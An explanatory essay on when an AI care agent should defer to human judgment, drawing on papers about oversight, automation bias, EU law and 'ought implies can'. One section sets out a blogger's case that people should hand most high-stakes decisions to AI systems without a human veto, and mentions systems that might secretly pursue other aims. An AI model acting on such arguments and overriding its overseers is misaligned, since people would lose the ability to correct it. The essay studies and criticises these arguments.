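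In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that holds -5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob can first rule out one of the values that the box doesn't hold. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But half the time Bob values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less, so he opens some boxes he should leave shut and leaves others he should open. Letting him decide is then worth only 1.92, and Alice should decide for herself even though Bob knows more. (The paper reaches the same verdict using a different score, which contains an arithmetic slip.)

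A difference in values does harm only when it changes a decision. Suppose the manager always knows whether the woman would be better off moved, but counts an empty bed as a loss of 5. When she should stay at home, he compares -6 for moving her with -5 for leaving her, and leaves her. He decides as a perfect nurse would, so asking him is worth 4 at *p* = 0.5. If he counts the empty bed as a loss of 7, he moves her every time. Asking him is then worth 1, less than the 2 the agent would get by moving her without asking.

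Handing over every possible decision is much harder to justify than handing over one. Herrmann and colleagues cite a proof that Alice must have what they call total trust in Bob to hand him every decision, even if they have the same values. This means that whenever she learns that Bob expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must also expect it to be worth at least that much. If their values may differ, she must also come to share his preferences between options once she learns what he believes and wants. Probably no nurse meets this standard for every decision about the woman's life, but the agent only needs a decision about tonight.

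Having better options can matter more than judging accurately. In another of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes, while Bob can open those and two better ones. A box drawn at random is worth about 0.67 to Alice and 1.9 to Bob. Similarly, suppose the duty nurse can send a night carer with a heater, which is worth 5 whether or not the woman would have been better off moved. Asking this nurse is worth 4 even if she has no idea whether to move the woman. At *p* = 0.5, that is as much as the agent gains from asking a nurse who is always right but can only say "move" or "leave".

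The person also has to answer in time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes Electric Elves, software that researchers at the University of Southern California used for six months to schedule meetings and order meals. The software weighed the likely quality of each person's decision against the risk of no reply and the loss from waiting. Suppose a doctor who is always right has a 30 per cent chance of answering, and the agent moves the woman if he doesn't. At *p* = 0.5, calling him is worth 1.9, which is less than moving her without calling anyone. Calling a nurse who is right 80 per cent of the time and always answers is worth 2.4.

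### How well people oversee AI systems

Taking over when a system defers is one of several jobs that people call "human oversight". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as the nurse does when the agent calls her. In error detection, she reviews what the system has done and decides whether to override it. The most demanding job, which they call synergy, is to override the system when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the nurse and the system together do better than either would alone.

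The framework, a proposal for organising oversight, came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines. Gaube and colleagues haven't tested whether it reduces harm. In the research they cite, overseers miss bad outputs, fail to intervene effectively and sometimes introduce errors and biases of their own. The policy scholar Ben Green reviewed government policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that people often can't do what those policies require. He recommended that institutions do the overseeing instead. Gaube and colleagues think the worst outcome is an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no power to do so.

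One cause of failure is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka cites research in which AI recommendations strongly influenced practitioners who knew in general terms that the systems had limits. She also reports that COMPAS, software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, frequently settles cases by itself, although its makers didn't intend it to.

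Automation bias can cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose a nurse is right 90 per cent of the time when she judges for herself, so that asking her at *p* = 0.5 is worth 3.2. The agent's best guess is to move the woman, and it sends the nurse that recommendation along with the question. Each time she approves it without thinking, the agent gets the 2 it expected from acting on its guess, minus the 1 for asking. If she does this more than about 55 per cent of the time, the agent would do better not to ask her.

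This suggests that the agent should still send the nurse the records, but withhold its recommendation until she has given her own view. That won't help if she lacks the time to read the records.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI system narrows the overseer's choices. They showed 274 people, mostly without relevant experience, ten short videos of a delivery drone in flight. Each time the drone got into trouble, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, so that some people could choose from all six and others from four, two or one. It always left a correct action available on the first nine flights, but on the tenth every action led to a crash.

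Faas and colleagues found that people with a single available action chose correctly more often, and faster, than people with two, four or six. They also felt less responsible for the crash, and reported less understanding of the situation and a weaker causal link to what happened. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options. The accuracy result is surprising, because a random guess is more likely to be right with two options than with six.

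The AI system improved decisions only when it left people a single action to accept or reject. They rejected it only about 3 per cent of the time, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. The experiment used a simulation, and it measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. A nurse with a real patient might feel more responsible. But a care company could easily recreate the one-option condition by sending her a message whose only button says "confirm move". Her answers would then match the agent's, and asking her would do little except record her approval.

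### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

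These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and the later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The listed uses include deciding on a public authority's behalf who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. An agent that allocated publicly funded respite care might therefore count as high-risk, while a private company's scheduling software might not.

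Article 14 doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. An agent could move the woman without calling anyone and still comply, as long as a competent person was overseeing it and could stop the move. The article also doesn't require evidence that this person decides better than the system. If Susienka is right that people who know a system's limits still follow it, awareness of automation bias is only a modest safeguard.

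### Reasons to ask that don't depend on accuracy

A system could defer whenever the human is more likely to be right, or whenever the human would think it should have deferred. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that these two rules lead to very different behaviour when the human is wrong but wants to make the decision anyway, for instance because of a policy of keeping people in control. The calculations above support deferring only to people who are likely to improve the result, so deferring to anyone else needs another justification.

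Susienka argues from dignity that people should make at least some decisions, such as sentencing a defendant or refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment, even if an AI system would always reach the same answer as human experts. In her view, respect for the person affected requires someone who grasps what the decision means for that person's life, endorses it and takes responsibility for it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight", and says judges and doctors already owe it to defendants and patients because of their roles. She argues that an AI system can't do it because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She adds that people who hand over such decisions damage their own dignity, because they get less practice in moral judgement and stop asking whether the rules they apply are good ones.

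This argument may favour someone other than the person who is most often right. A duty nurse who takes forty such calls a night and has never met the woman may judge accurately but bear little moral weight. The woman's own doctor might bear more of it but know less about how she is tonight.

Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, and says that probability is no guide to an individual case. This is too strong, because a 90 per cent chance that a move will leave this woman confused is a good reason not to move her tonight. A nurse who remembers earlier patients reasons in much the same way. The dignity argument doesn't depend on this claim, because it would hold even if the system's judgement about her were perfect.

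Susienka doubts that a compromise in which the system decides and a human signs off would protect anyone's dignity. The human is under pressure to agree, and Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The drone experiment gives this worry some support, since people with nothing left to choose felt less responsible.

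When the human decides worse than the machine, deferring to the human out of respect lowers expected welfare. At *p* = 0.5, asking a nurse who is right 60 per cent of the time is worth 0.8, and moving the woman straight away is worth 2. Anyone who would still call the nurse must think that having a human decide is worth an expected loss of 1.2 in the woman's welfare. Many people would accept that loss before sending someone out of her home at night. But the woman bears it, and she is too ill to say whether she would accept it.

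Accountability is a separate reason for involving people. If the move goes badly, the family should have someone to question. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that this person need not review each decision. In its example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of the agent, and if she looked only at overall patterns, she would miss much of what matters to her. The paper proposes that she set rules, values and conditions for referral in advance, let the agent work within them, then inspect the results and revise the rules. She must answer for what the agent does even when she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

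The care company's manager could do the same by requiring the agent to call a nurse before moving anyone with dementia. He would have to answer to the family if a move harmed someone the rule didn't cover. This would make it clear who is accountable, but it wouldn't give the woman what Susienka thinks she is owed, because the manager would have written the rule without considering her in particular.

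Accountability can also make decisions worse. A nurse who expects blame for a bad move but not for a missed one has a reason to keep advising against moves. She may become like the nurse who was so wary of moves that it was better to move the woman straight away than to ask the nurse first. A company that wants both accountability and good decisions has to review the moves nobody made as well as those that went wrong.

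### Whether people can explain their decisions

People often prefer human decision makers because humans can give reasons, whereas many machine-learning systems are opaque. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, challenges this preference. She says people want an "aligned" explanation, one that gives the reasons that actually produced the decision, and argues that even an honest, rational judge often can't provide it.

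In her example, an empty self-driving car is heading for a crowded junction. A bystander, Turner, hacks the car and forces it to the right, where it hits a cyclist, Primo, who then sues. The judge is evenly split between a theory on which saving the crowd is a complete defence and one on which that defence fails because Turner used Primo as a mere means. Each theory implies that ruling the other way would be an obvious and serious wrong, so the judge can rationally toss a coin. But he can't rationally say so in his judicial opinion, because under both theories the case has a clear answer and a ruling that rested on a coin toss would be wrong. He therefore gives the reasons of whichever theory won the toss, even though he chose that theory because of the toss.

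Cox argues that the same difficulty arises when a judge leans towards one theory and weighs the stakes instead of tossing a coin. Her argument seems strong for courts but weaker for nurses. Suppose the duty nurse can't tell whether warmth or familiar surroundings matter more for the woman, and picks one. She can tell the daughter it was a close call, because admitting it doesn't make her decision wrong. Cox also allows that if stated reasons are unreliable, the decision maker's character may matter more. That could still favour humans, if people are better at judging one another's character than at judging a machine's dispositions.

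Cox does not conclude that machines should decide, either. Some defenders of machine decision-making say that people have a right only to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it, but she replies that this assumes someone knows what "better" means. Designers who are unsure may pick one objective and build it in, which ignores how much is at stake on the other views. If they are 60 per cent confident that only comfort matters and design the agent accordingly, it will move the woman for a trivial gain in comfort, even if overriding her lifelong wish to stay at home would be a grave wrong.

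Cox thinks it is more useful to ask whether to settle such doubts with one rule that covers many cases or one case at a time. A broad rule suits self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate in an emergency, whereas courts may exist partly to confront hard cases individually. The home-care agent makes one decision an evening and can phone a nurse, so its situation is more like a court's.

### Deferring too much

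Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. Far more people depend on the grid than give the system orders. If the system obeyed whoever was at the controls, one person's mistake or malice could cut off everyone's electricity. Respect for the operator's wishes is a poor reason to obey in that case, because other people would bear the harm. The same applies on a smaller scale if a relative phones the care agent and tells it to cancel the woman's night visit.

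Handing over control can be dangerous even when the human means well. As *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out, a self-driving car has to allow for the driver's reaction time, and an aircraft's control system can't just stop and wait. Situations that confuse a machine may also be too complex for people, or may be the ones where human biases are strongest. An agent's uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that a human will decide better.

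The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes much further, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. The blogger expects future systems to be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, and argues that almost every past society committed grave moral wrongs and that ours may be doing the same, for instance by ignoring wild animals' suffering. On this view, keeping humans in charge with AI advisers wouldn't be enough, because people would reject the advice they most needed. The blogger compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

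Before the handover, the proposal would require strong evidence that the systems weren't secretly pursuing other aims. The systems would also have to be skilled at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, far more intelligent than people and tested on less important decisions. They would need consistent and stable preferences too, which Bentham's Bulldog says current systems lack. So the argument doesn't imply that today's care agents should stop calling nurses, but it conflicts with any principle that humans must always make the final decision.

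Bentham's Bulldog responds to the objection that a handover would deprive people of a say by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, and that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. But voters can remove their representatives, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an early handover should ideally be reversible. Susienka would still object, because her argument applies even when the machine decides perfectly.

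It is also much harder to establish that a machine is better than people at care decisions than at chess, where anyone can see who won, because nobody sees how the woman would have fared in the other bed. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems surpass the best humans at philosophy, though philosophers who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which system is good at it. Care decisions also differ from chess in that the two sides may not have the same information. A nurse who visits the flat may notice something that isn't in the agent's records, such as a packed suitcase by the door, and then she can be right to overrule a system that usually decides better than she does.

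## Does "ought implies can" apply to machines?

On a night when no nurse is on duty, there may be nobody who can tell the agent whether the woman would be better off moved. Its makers might argue that the agent can't do what is best for her because it can't know what that is. They might add that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, so the agent has no duty to do what is best for her and may leave her at home.

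The argument uses "ought implies can", the principle that an agent is obliged to do only what it can do. Philosophers usually credit the principle to Immanuel Kant, though *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) traces it to Aristotle and a Roman legal maxim. Few people object when the principle excuses someone from doing the physically impossible, but it is more controversial when it excuses them from something they could do if they knew how.

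### What "can" might mean

Van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten versions of "ought implies can" using STIT ("seeing to it that"), a formal language for what agents bring about by their choices. The weakest version requires only that an agent's obligations don't contradict one another. A slightly stronger one requires that the act be possible at the moment. Opening a window involves no contradiction, but someone tied to a chair can't do it now. Even this version is too weak for most purposes, since a lunar eclipse is possible and nobody has a duty to cause one. Most versions therefore require ability, meaning that one of the agent's available choices would guarantee the result.

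Ability can mean several things, including having a general skill and knowing how to use it on a particular occasion. Four meanings of "can" matter in the home-care case.

| Meaning of "can" | What it requires | Can the agent do what is best for the woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The act involves no contradiction | Yes |
| Physical opportunity | Circumstances allow the act tonight | Yes, if a bed and an ambulance are free |
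| General ability | The agent has the skill and equipment for acts of this kind | Yes, because it can book moves and cancel them |
| Knowledge | The agent knows which of its acts would succeed | No |

Some of the ten versions also require that the agent could fail to do its duty. Under the strictest, "ought implies control", an agent has a duty to do something only if it could also prevent it from happening. Care software that must book a bed every evening has no such control. It can't avoid moving the woman or choose to leave her at home, so under this version it has no duty to do either. If the arrangement is wrong, somebody else must be at fault.

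### Where the argument fails

The makers' argument moves from "the agent doesn't know what is best" to "the agent can't do what is best". That step works only if "can" means that the agent knows which action is best. In every other sense, the agent can do what is best for her, because it can book the ambulance, which is best if she would be better off moved, or leave her at home, which is best otherwise.

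So the makers need a strong version of the principle, on which ignorance cancels a duty. A weaker view is that ignorance only excuses someone for failing to do their duty. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) starts from the idea that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but that a doctor who doesn't know how should be excused. The excuse protects the doctor from blame without implying that the patient had no claim to treatment.

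Even if the makers are right that the agent has no duty to do what is in fact best, it doesn't follow that the agent may leave her at home. It may still have a duty to maximise expected welfare, and ignorance doesn't prevent it from doing that. At *p* = 0.5, moving her has an expected welfare of 2 and leaving her has 0. The agent knows both figures and which command books the ambulance.

If *p* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent can't fulfil that duty either, but it can still avoid any option that is worse than another at every probability in the range. When a nurse who is always right is available, asking her is worth between 1 and 7 and leaving the woman is worth 0, so an agent that abstained by leaving the woman would breach a duty it could have kept. Without the nurse, neither moving the woman nor leaving her is worse at every probability, so this duty permits both.

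The principle can only remove duties, and removing a duty doesn't favour one option over another. If the agent's ignorance removed every duty concerning the woman's welfare, it would be free to send her to the respite home on a whim. To show that the agent should leave her at home, its makers have to show that this is the best thing it can knowingly do. They could argue that *p* is below 0.375, or that taking someone from her home requires a justification the agent lacks. Both arguments might be good, but they don't depend on "ought implies can".

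### The best act and the sensible act

The word "ought" is ambiguous too. According to *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective ought picks out the best decision, the one an ideal observer would hope you make. The subjective ought picks out the wisest decision given your evidence, so failing to follow it shows that something has gone wrong in you as an agent. The essay treats both as useful, but warns against going further to seek instructions that any agent could follow infallibly, since these risk becoming trivial.

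Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses "ought implies can" to argue against the view that people always ought to do what will in fact have the best consequences. She imagines that something important depends on her beating Anatoly Karpov, the former world chess champion. She can make each move in a sequence that would beat him, but she can't beat him because she doesn't know which sequence that is. She thinks people likewise can't produce the best consequences, because they don't know which actions would do so, and therefore have no duty to produce them.

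On her account, an agent is able to do something only if trying would make success significantly more likely. By this standard, the tennis player Pete Sampras could serve aces against most opponents, even though some of his serves missed. She also cites work by the logician Mark Brown on two inferences that seem valid but fail for ability. Someone who can do *A* or *B* may be unable to do *A* and unable to do *B*. For example, anyone can draw a red or black card from a face-down pack, but nobody can draw a red one at will, or a black one. And someone who does something may not have been able to do it, like a beginner who sinks a long putt by luck.

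Howard-Snyder considers the objection that a lucky winner was able to win. She replies that the view she is attacking would then have about one chance in a billion of being true. This is an odd concession, because the truth of a moral theory shouldn't depend on whether someone guesses correctly.

The philosopher Erik Carlson replied with the example of a safe. Someone who doesn't know the combination can still dial 448-961-5237, and if that is the right number, he ought to dial it. Andrić (2016) agrees with Howard-Snyder that the novice can't beat Karpov, but develops Carlson's reply. Under the theory, having the best consequences makes an act obligatory, but nobody is instructed to "produce the best consequences". The novice's duty is to play a particular series of moves, which she can do. *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (2009), a comment on Howard-Snyder's paper of the same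 title, says she doesn't take this kind of defence seriously enough, but maintains that other arguments from "ought implies can" defeat the theory even when it covers only acts people can perform.

Andrić's reply seems to make the theory consistent with the principle, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do. If the woman would be better off in the respite home, the agent's objective duty is to book the ambulance. The agent is able to book it, but can't use that duty to decide whether to do so, because it doesn't know where she would be better off.

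The chess case also exaggerates how helpless the care agent is. The novice must choose among a vast number of possible sequences, but the agent has only two options and, at *p* = 0.9, a 90 per cent chance of picking the better one. By Howard-Snyder's own standard, the agent then seems able to do what is best for the woman tonight. The comparison with Karpov is closer if every later effect of the move counts, including the effects on strangers that make people clueless about their acts.

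In a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 10, relief is worth 8, no treatment is worth 0 and death is worth -100. At even odds, B and C each have an expected value of -45. The doctor should give drug A, although she knows that it isn't the best drug.

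So an agent can know that its subjective duty differs from its objective one. The doctor would be reckless to try for the best result. But her ignorance doesn't justify sending the patient home untreated, because drug A is available and she knows what it does.

### The hidden coin

Puzzles by the philosopher John Horty make this more precise. Someone places a coin on a table and hides it from an agent, which can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe three versions, which differ only in what the agent gets for not betting.

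| Version | Correct bet | Refraining | Wrong bet | What the agent subjectively ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €5 | €0 | No duty to bet and none to refrain |
| 2 | €10 | €10 | €0 | Refrain |
| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 | Bet, on either side |

An earlier logic that has only an objective ought gives strange results. In version 1, a correct bet is better than refraining whichever side is up, so the agent knows it ought to bet, even though it might win nothing. In version 2, refraining guarantees €10, but the agent doesn't know it ought to refrain, because a correct bet would pay just as much. In version 3, the agent knows it ought to win but has no way of knowingly winning, which violates "ought implies can" in the knowledge sense.

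The later logic adds a subjective ought, based on comparing options across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. An option is ruled out if another does at least as well in every such situation and better in at least one. The agent subjectively ought to do whatever all the remaining options have in common.

In version 1, a winning bet on heads or tails pays 10, a losing bet pays 0, and refraining pays 5. No option is ruled out, so the agent may bet or refrain. In version 2, refraining pays 10, which rules out both bets. In version 3, refraining pays nothing, so each bet rules it out. Both remaining options involve betting, but not necessarily winning. The agent's subjective duty is therefore to bet, which it can knowingly do.

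The logic restores the principle by applying it only to the subjective ought. It also assumes that an agent has matching options in situations it can't tell apart, and that it always knows what it subjectively ought to do. In version 3, the agent still objectively ought to win, but it doesn't have to be able to win knowingly.

The agent is equally ignorant in all three versions, yet abstaining is optional in the first, required in the second and forbidden in the third. What it may do depends on how abstaining compares with the alternatives, so the makers can't conclude from its ignorance alone that it may abstain.

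The home-care case without a nurse resembles version 1. Moving the woman is worth 10 or -6, leaving her is worth 0 either way, and neither option rules out the other. If the agent could ask a nurse who is always right, without any loss, asking would be worth 10 or 0. That would rule out both alternatives, and the agent would have a duty to ask.

This test ignores probabilities, so it often leaves the agent free to choose. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds another ought, based on the agent's beliefs, under which the agent ought to do whatever follows from every option with the highest expected utility. In version 1 with even odds, every option is worth €5, so the agent may still choose any of them. If it thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance, betting on heads is worth €6, and the agent ought to do so.

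In their main example, an anaesthetist reads on a patient's chart that he hasn't eaten for hours. The chart is wrong, and the anaesthetic kills him. She did what she ought to have done given her justified belief, though objectively she ought not to have given the anaesthetic. Unlike Jackson's doctor, who knew which facts she lacked, the anaesthetist had no reason to suspect a mistake. If anyone deserves blame, it is whoever filled in the chart.

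### Whose obligation it is

A care agent might have duties of its own, like the anaesthetist, or none, like the chart. When people say a machine "ought" to do something, they may mean that the machine has an obligation, that its makers have one, or only that someone designed it to work that way.

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that a machine can have obligations if its behaviour can be explained both mechanically, in terms of circuits and algorithms, and by reasons the machine can give. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When asked why, it says that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water until they have a protective coating. If its owner can routinely make sense of its behaviour through such reasons, he can rationally treat it as an agent, even if he could also predict everything it does from its program.

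On Hooker's view, part of valuing happiness is doing what one can to promote it, within the limits of other moral principles. This view includes a version of "ought implies can". An agent that values the woman's welfare need not know how she would fare in both places, but if it can call a nurse and doing so would help, its ignorance doesn't excuse it from calling.

It is less clear whether current systems meet Hooker's condition. Language models' explanations for abstaining have proved unreliable, and the less reliable an agent's stated reasons are, the less justified people are in using them to explain its behavior.

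Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, assigns the obligation to the machine's makers. They choose what the machine is like, so they can meet their moral obligations partly through how they specify it. If they blamed the machine for doing what they designed it to do, they would be disowning their responsibility for the design. Bryson compares this to owning a dog or a car. If it kills a child, the owner may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not murder. She adds that even when a complex system behaves unexpectedly, its designers are still responsible for looking for such behaviour and taking account of it.

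Bryson bases this on people's "perfect control" over when and how they create a robot. That overstates anyone's control over a system that learns from data, but the comparison with the dog doesn't depend on perfect control. Owners control their dogs imperfectly and are still responsible for keeping them on a lead.

On another, deflationary view, "ought" describes a specification and nobody has an obligation. A lift ought to stop at the floor someone selects, but it does no wrong if it fails to. "Ought implies can" then becomes a rule for writing specifications, because a specification that no machine can meet is useless. Bryson applies the principle in much this way when she excludes ethical systems that are computationally or logically intractable, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

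The deflationary view adequately describes how the care agent works, but it is not adequate for dealing with harm. If the specification says "leave her at home whenever *p* is unknown" and she falls ill from the cold, her daughter will want to know who wrote it and whether they should have written something better, which are questions about the makers' obligations. Bryson's view seems the most useful for present care agents, and it leaves open whether a later machine might also have duties.

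### Inability by design

The agent's inability looks less like an excuse once its makers' conduct is in question. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time can't avoid the pedestrian, but he could have stayed out of the car. Howard-Snyder accepts this kind of limit on her own argument. She says ignorance doesn't excuse people when it results from their own moral or intellectual failings, just as other inabilities don't excuse people who caused them.

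Much of the care agent's ignorance has a similar origin. The company followed up only half of the residents it moved. It may also have left the agent unable to phone a nurse, or had it handle each resident's case in a separate session with no memory of the others. If inability always cancelled duties, the company could reduce what its software owed to residents by making the software worse.

Some philosophers say that the drunk driver no longer has a duty to stop in time but breached an earlier duty to stay sober. Others say that he still has that duty and that his inability is no defence. The difference matters little for the company, which has something to answer for on either view.

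A more modest version of the principle addresses this directly. Van Berkel and Lyon include it among their ten under the name "ought implies normatively able". It says that an agent ought to be able to do what it ought to do. In their notation, this is

⊗φ → ⊗◇[*i*]φ

where ⊗φ means that φ ought to be the case for agent *i*, and ◇[*i*]φ means that some choice open to the agent would bring φ about. The ordinary version, ⊗φ → ◇[*i*]φ, lacks the second ⊗. Under the ordinary version, learning that the agent can't do something shows that it had no duty to do it. Under the modest version, the duty may remain, and the inability is a fault that somebody ought to repair.

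Suppose the agent ought to move residents only when they would be better off moved. On the modest version, it ought to be able to tell when they would be. But its makers can't fully give it that ability, because each resident spends the night in only one place and nobody can observe how they would have fared in the other. If "ought implies can" means that the agent has no duty to do the impossible, then its makers have no duty to give it this ability in full.

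At *p* = 0.5, an agent that can't phone anyone does best by moving the woman, which has an expected value of 2. After subtracting the penalty for asking, phoning a nurse who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 2.4, and phoning one who is always right is worth 4. Over 300 such evenings, leaving out the phone line therefore loses 120 in expected welfare if the nurse is the less reliable one and 600 if she is the perfect one. A company that left out the line to save money can't excuse that loss by saying its agent had nobody to ask.

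### When the calculation is too hard

Some inabilities are nobody's fault, because no machine could overcome them. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how much computation moral theories require. The paper introduces the problem with a salad bar. If ingredients can taste good separately and awful together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years at one a second. At a billion a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (The paper prints 37 billion years, apparently by mistake.)

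Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. The number of possible salads doubles with each new ingredient, so searching through all of them is not tractable. Stenseke collects similar results for tasks that a moral agent might have to perform.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Search all plans for the best set of *n* actions | 2ⁿ possibilities |
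| Search all plans for the best order of *n* actions | *n*! possibilities, or about 3.6 million for ten actions |
| Work out exact probabilities in a network of causes | No known method is fast in every case |
| Approximate those probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy | No known method is fast in every case |
| Plan with incomplete information and no time limit | No program can solve every case |

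Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". The conclusion extends to machines that reason with general rules or learn from examples, because they run into limits similar to those facing machines that judge acts by their consequences. Stenseke also lists a logic of obligation, a deontic STIT logic, in which no program can determine, for every formula, whether it could be true. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen report that their belief-based logic avoids this problem.

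A machine might only have to come close to the best plan. Stenseke points out that approximation is often intractable too, but these results concern guarantees that hold in the worst case. An agent can still search for one minute and then carry out the best plan it has found, without any guarantee of how close that plan is to the best. Stenseke similarly recommends that developers aim for the "best possible" with limited resources, and acknowledges that machine learning often works better in practice than the theory suggests.

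These results hardly affect the home-care case. The agent has two or three options for one resident, and comparing them takes a line of arithmetic. Even with 30 residents, it can decide about each one separately unless they compete for the same beds or ambulances. It lacks a reliable *p*, and more computing power wouldn't supply one.

Where the results do apply, they don't favour abstaining. If an agent can't calculate which of a billion plans is best, it also can't calculate whether doing nothing is better than all of them. But it can compare doing nothing with the plans it has examined, and act on that comparison.

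Stenseke proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis". Applied to moral theories, the thesis is that a theory meant to guide action should set only problems that its followers can solve with the resources they have. This is "ought implies can" applied to computation. It might help to distinguish an agent that acted wrongly from one that lacked time or memory. But under the thesis alone, a company would have weaker obligations if it bought a cheaper computer, so the thesis has to be combined with a duty on the company to provide adequate resources.

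In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) bases a similar argument on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti imagines a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. Civilians gather near the target, and the drone has to decide whether to abort. If its moral calculation never finishes, it strikes without having decided to. No checking program could guarantee in advance that every such calculation would finish, so Passamonti concludes that machines that learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents.

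The conclusion doesn't follow, because Turing showed only that no single method can determine whether every program stops. Engineers can often prove that a particular program does. They can also add a timer that makes the drone abort if it hasn't reached a decision within two seconds. Passamonti says a human operator would always decide, if only to carry on, but offers no evidence, and people do freeze in emergencies.

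The drone is more useful as a warning about what happens when the timer runs out, because the machine kills the civilians if it takes no new action. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if someone has already booked the woman's ambulance and the agent is still calculating when it arrives. Doing nothing further may be the wrong fallback, so the makers have to choose one for each situation.

### What people think obligation requires

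Philosophers have often treated "ought implies can" as part of the ordinary meaning of "ought", a claim psychologists can test. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments in which people judged whether someone was morally obligated to do something they were unable to do. The researchers varied the kind, duration and extent of the inability, the seriousness of the consequences of inaction, and the moral vocabulary in the questions.

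In studies by Buckwalter and Turri, people repeatedly said that someone who couldn't fulfill a moral obligation still had it. In one comparison, their judgments of obligation were the same whether or not the person could perform a physical action, but their judgments of blame did depend on ability. The researchers conclude that commonsense morality rejects the principle that "ought implies can".

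Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, dispute Buckwalter and Turri's conclusion. They ran their own studies to show that problems in the earlier design had produced the result, and found that with an improved design people judged that obligation does depend on ability. Such experiments are generally difficult to interpret because a question about obligation can be read in two ways. Someone who says that a paralysed bystander "is obligated" to save a drowning child may mean that this particular bystander must save the child now, or only that bystanders in general have a duty to save drowning children.

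The dispute is about how people use moral words, and most people could be wrong about what morality requires. But it matters to the makers' argument, which gets much of its appeal from seeming like common sense. If Buckwalter and Turri are right, ordinary morality rejects the principle the makers rely on. If Kurthy and colleagues are right, the makers may keep the principle, but they still have to show that leaving the woman at home was the best thing the agent could knowingly do.

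The separation of blame from obligation may be the most useful finding for cases like hers. Her daughter could think the agent ought to have moved her mother, accept that it had no way of knowing this, and blame the company for not giving it a nurse to call.

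## What current AI agents are told to do, and whether they know when to stop

An agent that can call a nurse must still recognise when to call her. Developers try to guide that judgment with written rules, and researchers have begun to test whether agents stop when they should.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, because failing to help usually has downsides of its own. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid stalling while it waits for a reply, for instance by doing other work after asking a question, or by making choices that people can undo. Anthropic asks for special caution just before a destructive step, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

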